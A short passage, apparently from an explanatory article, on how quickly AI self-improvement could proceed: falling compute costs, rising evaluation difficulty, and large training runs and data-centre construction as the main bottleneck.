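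The costs in the last column can also fall. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given AI workload keeps falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. Engineering costs are falling fastest because AI is doing more of the work. Harder tests, however, may get more expensive because people will find it difficult to judge systems that are better than they are.

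Large experiments and training runs are the most serious recurring obstacle and the main reason to expect a slow explosion. Rounds of improvement could follow each other within months if developers can make several on the computers they already have. But if every round needs a much larger data centre, each will take at least as long as building one.
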